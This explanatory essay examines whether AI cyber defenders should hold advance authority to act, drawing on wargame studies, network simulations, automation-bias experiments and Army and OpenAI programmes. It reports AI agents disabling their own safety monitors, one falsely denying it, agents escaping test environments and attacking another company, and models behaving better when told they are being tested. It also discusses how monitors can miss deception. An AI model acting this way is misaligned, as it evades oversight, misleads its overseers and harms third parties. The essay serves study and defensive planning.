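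Some successes would be hard to recognise even if someone investigated them, because acting in time can remove the evidence that action was needed. If *Stark* had shot down the Mirage at 9:06, just before it launched a missile, the dead pilot would have been from a country on fairly good terms with the United States. Iraq would have said he meant no harm, and investigators might have blamed a nervous crew for an unnecessary killing.

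Errors can also be missing from the records, so the bias runs both ways. If a report wrongly identifies a dead farmer as an insurgent, nobody may ever correct it. Near misses can also go unrecorded. In June 1988 the USS *Halyburton* ordered a British Airways flight near Dubai to turn, which took it dangerously close to another civilian aircraft. The incident was recorded because air traffic controllers in Dubai formally protested.

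The accident reports are therefore good evidence of how standing authority fails but not of how often, because a failure rate would require a record of every encounter, including those where nothing happened. The US Navy was already collecting something close to this in the Gulf. According to the Navy, ships had to file a report each time they warned an unidentified aircraft, and *Stark*'s crew were gathering data for one of these reports when the Mirage turned towards them.

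## Experiments: AI models and human-machine teams under time pressure

Investigators of real shootdowns rarely know how many similar encounters ended harmlessly. In an experiment, researchers can put a model or a person through the same kind of decision hundreds of times and count every outcome. But nobody dies if the answer is wrong, and the attacker is usually a script. Some researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated military crises. Others have tested how AI defenders handle intrusions in simulated networks, or whether people who must approve a machine's action notice when it is wrong.

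### Language models in simulated crises

The early studies used models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries and began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

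That study had no human players, whereas *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. In 48 teams, the experts advised the president as Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near Taiwan, and set rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

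The president's orders in the game were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. When the briefing included these orders, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 chose less often to hold fire until the president approved. The first priority may have influenced the models most. Someone who writes a standing instruction for an AI defender could likewise make it less restrained, while believing that a closing warning against escalation had made it more cautious.

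In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced a move and secretly chose their actual move, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions.

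Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. On Payne's scale, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest move in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose a nuclear campaign "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation occasionally replaces a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and it turned this campaign into all-out war. Such replacements led to two of the three all-out wars in the tournament.

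Governments grant standing authority mainly for when time is short, so a model that is restrained only when it has plenty of turns left is a poor candidate for it. But Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think about each one. Nobody can retaliate after a game's known last turn, which makes a final strike safer than it would be in reality. Payne also concedes that the deadline games had different plots, such as a regime fighting for survival, which may explain part of the change.

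League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a few games about a border dispute and got a different result. Their AI players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes followed only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models. However, their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and League and Dawson can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the training texts, because published work on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down. If League and Dawson are right, whoever grants authority to an AI defender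 should set its objective as carefully as the conditions that trigger that authority.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test of single decisions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models variations of 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn. Even a 2% chance at every choice would lead to nuclear use in just under half of such games, so the number of turns alone can't explain Payne's 95%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which suggests that the opponent or the plot made a large difference.

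The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A government therefore can't learn from one test how a model would use an authority. Consistency is not enough either, because Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often.

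Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 20.7. When the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", every model's score fell, and the average dropped to 7.3. Evaluators who make their purpose obvious may therefore overestimate how restrained a model will be in use.

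In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, while emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the prompt, and some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game, so these refusals are weak protection against someone who wants to misuse the model.

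We don't yet know whether current models escalate more than people, because Payne, Jensen and Chupilkin had no human players for comparison. Wargames can expose failures, but Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that they can't show a model is safe for consequential use. The failures wargames have exposed are a good reason not to give today's models advance authority to use force, but they are much less relevant to a defender that can only isolate computers.

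### How a simulated network works

Researchers test AI defenders for containment mostly in the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions in which software protects a simulated network. The first two had 13 computers and lasted 100 steps, according to *Ask the Expert* (2026). The fourth, CAGE 4, lasts 500 steps and has a team of five defenders who each see only part of the network. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, describe its rules. Simulated employees go about their work while a scripted attacker tries to spread from a contractor's network. A typical attack goes like this:

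| Stage | What the attacker does | What a defender can do | What costs points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Gets into a computer after an employee falls for a phishing message | Analyse the computer or set up a decoy | Nothing yet |
| Spread | Finds and breaks into other computers | Remove malicious processes or block traffic between zones | Blocked traffic that employees needed |
| Control | Gains administrator rights | Restore the computer from a clean copy | Work that employees lose while it is down |
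| Damage | Degrades or disrupts services | Restore the computer | Failed services and completed attacks |

Defenders can only lose points, so a score closer to zero is better. A defender loses points for interrupting work if it restores every suspicious computer, and for failed services if it never restores any. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that the simulator also deducts a point for every restore, a penalty the published reward tables don't list. This penalty made up 41% of the points lost by KEEP, a leading defender that learned by trial and error in the simulator. By one measure, fewer than half of KEEP's restores were correct.

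A flat one-point penalty is a poor measure of the harm done by needless disruption. Restoring an idle laptop disrupts very little, but restoring a hospital's records server at the wrong moment could delay treatment. As Castro and colleagues point out, the score also leaves out silent theft, because it counts only lost service. The defender would lose no points if an attacker took over a computer and quietly copied its files.

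### Trained defenders and language models

Castro and colleagues compared a trained team based on KEEP with a team run by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Across several types of attacker, the trained team averaged −493 points and the language-model team −2,547. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the GPT-4o-mini team did worse than having no defenders. Castro and colleagues ran only two games per setup, but the gap between the two teams' averages is several times larger than the spread in either team's scores.

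The trained team had an advantage because it had practised in the simulator with the same score used in the comparison. The language model's instructions didn't mention the score and included a warning that restoring a computer disrupts its users. Castro and colleagues suspect that this warning discouraged the models from restoring computers. The models also sometimes misread messages from their teammates.

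A game took 45 seconds with the trained team and 4,705 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. The language model took about two seconds per decision, which is slow for software but far faster than reaching an administrator by phone. The simulator waits for every answer, so response time did not affect the score. *Ask the Expert* avoids most of the delay by using a language model to guide a smaller defender while it trains.

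Small score differences between trained defenders mean little. Rice and colleagues found that two identical defenders could score up to 15 points apart over 100 games, and the top two entries on the competition's leaderboard were fewer than 5 points apart. The choice of attacker mattered much more. When they made the scripted attacker gain control faster and spend more effort on disruption, the losses of KEEP and another leading defender, H-MARL, grew about sixfold. Even that attacker acted according to fixed probabilities, whereas a real one could study the defender and look for its blind spots.

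Rice and colleagues also let a scripted supervisor overrule the defenders. The simulator ignored any order that reached a defender during another action, and gave no error message. Holding each order until the defender was free improved scores by 25 to 28 points against the usual attacker and by 173 to 316 points against the harsher attacker. A human supervisor of a real defender would need to know whether an order had arrived, and a stop order would have to interrupt work in progress.

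Defenders that learn in a simulator may also struggle outside it. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success rates were as low as 66% when defenders moved to a test network with real software. Simulators leave out many of the complications of real software, such as commands that fail and programs that depend on each other. *BlueSTAR* (2026) therefore skips the simulator and runs a language-model defender on test networks with real industrial controllers.

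### Acting alone or waiting for a reviewer

The simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of pre-delegation. It used a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day run. In one version, a person reviewed every alert, with delays typical of working hours. In the other, the model isolated a machine or account whenever it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it classified as harmless and passed the rest to a person.

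| | A person reviews everything | The model acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The model was about three times as fast but contained only about half as many attacks, largely because it closed alerts about real attacks. The median times cover only the attacks each version contained, so the model may look faster partly because it caught easier cases.

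The model had standing authority to isolate machines and to close alerts. It made 16 isolations a day and two were wrong, at least one because an engineer's work during an incident looked like an attack. It was therefore right seven times out of eight, well above the one-in-fifty threshold for isolating a server in the earlier calculation. Raising the required confidence to 95% only reduced the wrong isolations from 2 a day to 1.3. Closing alerts did much more harm, because nobody looked again at the attacks the model had dismissed. These results favour letting the model isolate machines while a person decides which alerts to dismiss, although that would bring back many of the human reviews.

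Models also differ in how soon they act. *OpenSec* (2026) lets language models contain an attack when some of the evidence is misleading. GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth step, before the attacker could spread, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 70% of the episode investigating first. A model that detects attacks well may still judge poorly when to act. It could classify 94% of alerts correctly and still isolate machines in response to 97% of them. Attackers can hide instructions in malicious files that cause such a model to isolate healthy machines.

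Confirming that a machine is clean is harder than isolating it. In *SecRespond* (2026), 23 leading models examined disk snapshots and security alerts from 10 compromised cloud machines. No model found and repaired every problem on any machine. The models dealt reliably with problems that the alerts had exposed but struggled to find intrusions that had triggered no alerts. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may understate what is now possible. It still suggests that the authority to isolate a machine should be separate from the authority to return it to service.

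### Whether human approval catches machine errors

Waiting for approval is worth the delay only if the approver would stop a bad action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with an AI agent that sometimes tried to exceed its task. In the ordinary human-in-the-loop version, people approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts, so q, the chance that an approver catches an error, was about 0.6. People who had written their own permission policy in advance approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them, though these may have been harder cases because the policy had already dealt with the others.

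The policies themselves worked badly. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote a policy blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those in the ordinary version. Only 16 of them wrote policies, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Still, the result suggests that advance rules may let through actions that their author would have refused case by case.

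People who approve an AI agent's actions often see too little to judge them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the conventional approval screen as showing a proposed action but not its details, what the agent did earlier or what the action would lead to. With such a screen, an approver could let an agent complete a forbidden task through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

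Even with good information, people tend to trust automated advice too much and discount evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approver usually faces the same imbalance in effort, since approving takes one click and refusing requires investigation.

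*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affected people who assessed pathology images with AI advice. A time limit did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made people rely more on the advice, including when it was wrong, and appeared to make the resulting errors more severe. However, the advice also reduced the overall drop in performance that the time limit caused. A hurried reviewer may therefore benefit from a good AI defender but offer little protection against a bad one. The pressure in this experiment was artificial, and people might respond differently to an attack on their own hospital.

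These experiments may overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it.

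The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were also professionals, but they had only about a minute to decide. An administrator who knows the network, can read the logs independently and has twenty minutes is a much better check. The same administrator would be a worse check on the seventy-sixth alert of the day, especially if the attacker had designed that alert to look routine.

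## Observed use: AI agents that already hold standing permissions

An administrator with seventy-six alerts to review in a day will want software to handle some of them without human approval, and most organisations already allow this. Antivirus programs were quarantining files automatically long before AI agents existed, and many security products now lock accounts and disconnect computers too. AI agents are taking on work that already relies on standing permissions, but unlike virus scanners, they also have to interpret instructions in ordinary language.

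### Containment that nobody approves

Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR* describes how a widely used security product can act against an attack without anyone approving it first. Defender combines signals from computers, email and user accounts. When they point with high confidence to an attack such as ransomware, it can cut a computer off from the rest of the network or disable the account the attacker is using. An administrator can reverse the action later. If the computer is critical, such as the server that checks everyone's password, Defender blocks only some of its connections, because isolating it completely would lock out the whole organisation.

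Customers also decide when Defender needs approval to clean up malicious files. They can let it act alone, require approval every time, or require approval only for files in core system folders, where a mistake would do most harm. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus program to mistake a core part of Windows for a virus and quarantine it. Computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. The program was using its authority as intended, but its description of the virus was wrong, much like the Patriot computer's overly broad description of an anti-radiation missile.

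A much larger failure came from an update, without any quarantine. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file describing new signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file referred to a 21st piece of data when the program reading it supplied only 20, and the error crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed before they could download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

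Some customers had tried to guard against this by setting CrowdStrike's software to install new versions only after other customers had tried them. But that setting didn't cover these smaller files, which went to everyone at once, so the customers had given CrowdStrike a broader standing authority than they realised. If the company had sent the file to one computer in a hundred and waited, roughly 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages, though this means most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

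An AI defender that thousands of organisations use would carry the same risk. Its copies would share weaknesses, so one misleading pattern could make them all isolate healthy machines at once. A limit on how many machines each hospital's defender may isolate would not prevent this, because every copy could stay within its own limit.

### The Army's agents

The US Army is giving AI agents some of the jobs of its human network defenders. Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks networks for the Army, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build the agents. The task force had about ten people, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", and its agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day.

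Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says it trains its agents to the same standard as people. Each agent has a specific job, such as examining individual computers for signs of an intruder, and a record of its qualifications. It practises in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach the real network, and then goes on a mission "with a human watching", as Eubank put it in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Operators check its work and retrain it after mistakes. As the agents improve, the command gradually loosens their limits.

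In August Eubank said that people still made every decision about risk. In October he said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and credited the command's "tight framework", according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). His remarks don't make clear whether an agent may isolate a computer on the real network before a person agrees.

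This is the command's own account, and Eubank didn't define straying or say how many actions his claim covered. The number matters because it determines how low a rate of straying the record can support. If the agents had taken 1,000 independent actions without straying, an outsider could be 95% confident that the true rate of straying was below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of actions). After 100 actions, the upper limit would be about 3%.

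Even a long clean record would apply mainly to the conditions in which the agents earned it, when they had narrow jobs and people checked their work. The record provides little evidence of how the agents will act when the command loosens a limit and lets them do things they couldn't do before. Retraining also weakens that evidence, because correcting one mistake in a model can change its behaviour elsewhere. Loosening limits in steps is still much better than removing them all at once, since a mistake after a small step will probably be small. But Eubank described only how the limits would be loosened, and a commander also needs to know what would cause them to be restored.

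### Project Griffin

Under a separate programme, Project Griffin, the Army wants software that acts on alerts by itself. In August 2026 it asked companies to propose a system called IRON for the Army's part of the Pentagon network. IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* and DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describe the request's terms, which cover many of the parts of a standing authority.

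| Part | What the Army asked for |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Malicious behaviour or "anomalous conditions" that reach thresholds administrators can adjust |
| Permitted action | Seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to patching software |
| Permitted targets | The Army's part of the network |
| Reporting | An automatic record of every action |
| Withdrawal | A "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at higher levels within seconds, and an undo function |

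The trigger is the weakest part, because IRON would have to distinguish an intruder from an engineer who logs in at three in the morning to repair a server, and both are anomalies. The kill switch helps only with pending actions, so the Army would have to rely on the undo function for anything IRON does immediately. That function works well for a firewall block, but a software patch can be harder to undo if other programs have started to depend on it.

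Army officials have not settled how independent the system should be. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions (AFCEA, *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*). In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 submissions. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, puts the combined value of the pilot at $2.6 million. The pilot has no results yet.

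Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who defends the Pentagon's networks as a whole, is more wary. He agrees that the military must automate, because fixed defences will not hold against AI attackers. But he pointed out that an infantryman with a radio may be at the other end of the circuit. If an agent changed a setting that Stanton didn't understand, it might end up "severing communications while we've got troops in contact", a risk he called unacceptable in DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026).

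His example shows that it isn't enough for an action to be reversible, because the soldier needed the connection during the minute an administrator would take to restore it. Stanton suggested trying changes first on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, which could reveal that a seemingly unimportant switch carries a platoon's radio traffic. The copy would need constant updating, and an attack may leave no time to consult it. It would be more useful before an attack, for listing the machines that an agent must not touch without asking.

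Army Cyber Command is also seeking agents that would operate inside other people's networks. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October it and a partner organisation picked one company's bid for the ECHOTRIBBLE programme. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Its main focus is offensive missions, according to documents The Intercept obtained. Unlike Eisenhower's bomber crews, who could have heard a recall, an agent inside an air-gapped network may be unable to receive an order to stop, so its developers would have to build in every limit beforehand. The Army had planned a prototype for about November 23, but had not yet awarded the contract in mid-October.

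### Agents that treated instructions as permission

Eubank avoided the big commercial models for his agents, partly because of their cost. Those models have a longer and less reassuring public record. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had weakened the systems used to monitor them.

In the first incident, on October 3, an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off security alerts. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

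OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and had not worked out whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. Excessive zeal fits the first case fairly well. Someone who asks a colleague not to post in the chat would still want to be warned of a fire, but the instruction doesn't include that exception. The second agent's false denial is more worrying, though the agent may have lost track of what it had copied.

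Either way, the person who gave the instruction did not realise it involved security. This problem differs from a badly drafted trigger. Eisenhower's lawyers and aides could argue for years over one document, but an AI agent combines its standing authority with whatever else people have told it that day. For example, a hospital might carefully limit what its defender can do, and then a technician might ask it to "keep things quiet during the inspection".

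The hospital can protect itself without knowing which explanation is right. Clearer wording would help an overzealous agent but do little about an evasive one, whereas blocking access to the monitor's controls would stop either from switching it off. If IRON writes its own account of each action, that account could be false because the agent is mistaken or dishonest, so the firewall that carries out the command should keep a separate log.

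The most serious incidents have involved agents that left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. According to DefenseScoop, other companies have also reported incidents, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An Army official describing Project Griffin's requirements called the attack on Hugging Face a "reality check". He said that nobody had intended the damage, and that adversaries would be trying to cause it.

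A defender that works around restrictions is especially dangerous because restrictions keep containment inside the defender's own systems. Suppose a hospital's agent traces an intruder to a supplier's server that it has no permission to enter. A trustworthy agent would stop and tell someone, but a less reliable one might get in another way, and the hospital would then have broken into another company's computer.

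### Test rates and incident counts

These cases show that agents sometimes exceed their limits, but not how often. Tests can measure a rate because researchers know the total number of runs. Even a low rate can make a violation likely over many tasks. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of exceeding its limits in each task, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks.

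The rate of misbehaviour in a test designed to look for it may be higher than in ordinary use, because most tasks probably offer less temptation. The test rate could also be too low, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, like the models in Chupilkin's experiment.

A test result also applies only to the model tested. Officials on Project Griffin have told suppliers to keep their agents' running costs down, which is usually done by switching to a cheaper model. An authority that a hospital granted after testing one model should not pass automatically to its replacement. Such a transfer would be like sub-delegation under the nuclear instructions, with authority passing to an officer the president had never met.

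For deployed agents, there are counts of incidents but no incident rates. OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 it had published 19 cases. It has monitored tens of millions of interactions involving the coding agents it uses internally, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

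Published counts of misbehaviour are a minimum, so dividing one number by the other doesn't show that agents misbehave less than once in a million interactions. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and not all of them came from the agents it was monitoring. The monitor also misses things, and an agent that turns it off removes both the check and the evidence. Anthropic's first count was also too low, because its review overlooked a fourth cybersecurity incident, which the company reported in September.

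Some incidents also fall between the two categories. In these, agents escaped from test environments and attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. These incidents are good evidence that a model will act this way when it has real access, but they can't show how often customers' agents would, because those agents do different work under different limits.

### A stop order that takes 35 seconds

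In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research models. A job's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that the company built the system after an AI had got around its restrictions and an alert had not led to the expected stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's wider approach to containing and monitoring models.

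The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it either raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on the risk. It stops a job by sending the job's identification number to Control Room. An agent has to request more output from the model for each new step, and the software that handles these requests rejects them if the job no longer has permission. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh at every request. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

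Thirty-five seconds is fast for an organisation, but it leaves an agent time to take another 17 steps after the order. This assumes two seconds per decision, the pace of the small language model in Castro and colleagues' simulated network. Refusing further output also doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

The time taken to stop a job is measured from when a person or system gives the order. When the monitor pauses a job itself, it uses pre-delegated authority, and no person has to be awake. If it only raises an alert, the job continues while staff decide what to do. If they took half an hour, a faster switch would hardly help, because most of the delay would come from making the decision, as it did on September 11.

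Some triggers need little judgement. If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Software can detect a connection much as Phalanx can measure a missile's speed, and a training job has no legitimate reason to make one. Deciding whether an agent's plan is deceptive is much harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A monitor that reads the reasoning may therefore miss the deception.

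Control Room also has a safe default. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. Under the nuclear instructions, by contrast, a commander who lost contact with Washington could gain authority. But the October incidents involved losing a monitor, and a missing monitor raises no alerts, just like one that has found nothing wrong. To detect the loss, a job would need to lose its permission whenever its monitor stopped sending a regular signal.

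Stopping by default is reasonable for OpenAI because a mistaken halt mainly wastes computing time and causes delay. The same default would be dangerous for a hospital's defender, because an intruder could disable it by crashing the control system or faking evidence that the defender had gone wrong. The hospital might do better to let a defender that has lost contact keep one or two narrow permissions, such as isolating a computer that is rapidly encrypting files, and lose the rest until an administrator is back in touch.

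## Proposals and laws: what AI defenders could be authorised to do in advance

A hospital or an electricity company can give its AI defender passwords, a map of the network and as much computing power as the budget allows, all of which a hostile AI has to steal. But the defender can lose this advantage if it has to wait for approval. Suppose a hostile agent begins on five of a company's computers and doubles that number every ten minutes. A defender authorised to isolate up to ten computers can end the attack if it acts at once. If it waits forty minutes for permission, the agent will have spread to 80 computers.

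### Matching a hostile AI's strategy

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out a hopeful view of such contests, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory. In certain games the first player can always do at least as well as the second, because the first player could use any plan that would win for the second. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, people with aligned AI and similar resources have a strategy that works about as well, though not necessarily the same one. If aligned systems control 99% of the world's computers and money, people should end up with roughly 99% of the influence.

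Christiano offered this as an assumption to test, and it can fail in ways that matter for defence. An AI that defers to its users inherits their mistakes and delays. If they take an hour to answer, the defender loses that hour no matter how many computers it has, and standing authority is one way to avoid the delay.

A faster defender helps less against threats, because it can only make the threatened harm more difficult to cause. Suppose a blackout would cost a city $100 million and cost a hostile agent nothing. If the city thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent will carry out a threat to cause one, paying up to $30 million looks better than refusing. The city can't make the same threat in return, because the agent doesn't depend on the city's power supply.

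Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic in a 2022 essay on defending the world against out-of-control AI. He argued that aligned AI would be handicapped because its owners would expect it to obey the law and respect other people's property, and might not trust it enough to let it act without them. An out-of-control AI would have none of these limits. He also thought that destroying things is often easier than protecting them, so defenders might fail even with far more resources. Advance authority would remove only part of the handicap, because a company can authorise a defender to act alone on some of its own computers but not to break into anyone else's.

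The defenders' advantage in resources should be greatest against an AI that attacks early, while it is still weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why an AI might do this. An AI that expects its developers to delete it may do better by taking a small chance of success than by accepting certain defeat. It may also overestimate its chances, or have aims well short of taking over the world.

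*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to a RAND paper on protecting infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence, points to another benefit of defences that work at the moment an AI tries to do harm. They would also work against an obedient AI used by a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. This is plainly true of containment. It is much harder to say whether any such defence could hold against a superintelligence.

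### The cost of planning late

If nobody stops a rogue AI early, the remaining options are bad. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could try alone and at short notice once an AI had spread around the world.

The most drastic proposal is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear states might mistake them for a first strike. Ordinary buildings would also shield many of the computers inside.

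The government could instead try to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of its address system have their headquarters in the United States. But most address lookups would keep working for about a day from stored copies, and an AI could avoid them by using numerical addresses. A shutdown would also cut off the people trying to coordinate a response.

Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though still highly speculative. One would be a "hunter/killer" AI that spreads from computer to computer and removes the rogue AI. It could run in well-equipped data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on hacked devices. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under human control, as long as an AI's abilities depend on its computing power. He isn't sure that an AI can be both strong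 enough to win and restricted enough to control.

Someone tried a crude version of this idea in August 2003. A worm called Welchia broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed the security update that would have kept Blaster out. Welchia's search for more computers to infect produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

A defender that stays on its owner's network avoids that problem. Vermeer's comparison leaves out local measures, such as dividing a network or cutting power to a data centre. But he concludes that if governments and their partners planned together before a crisis, they could rely on fast local and national responses instead of one drastic global action.

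Officials seem to want such plans but lack them. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour crisis exercise with four groups playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyber attack had taken over vehicles, drones and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents that no one controlled had carried out the attack.

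If the attacker was China, the players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

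The players also asked for things that should have existed before the attack, including a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, a way to shut down particular systems without catastrophic effects on the public, and rules of engagement for a rogue AI. The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people would find missing, but they can't show that the missing plans would work. The scenario also assumed that the agents had already spread worldwide. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

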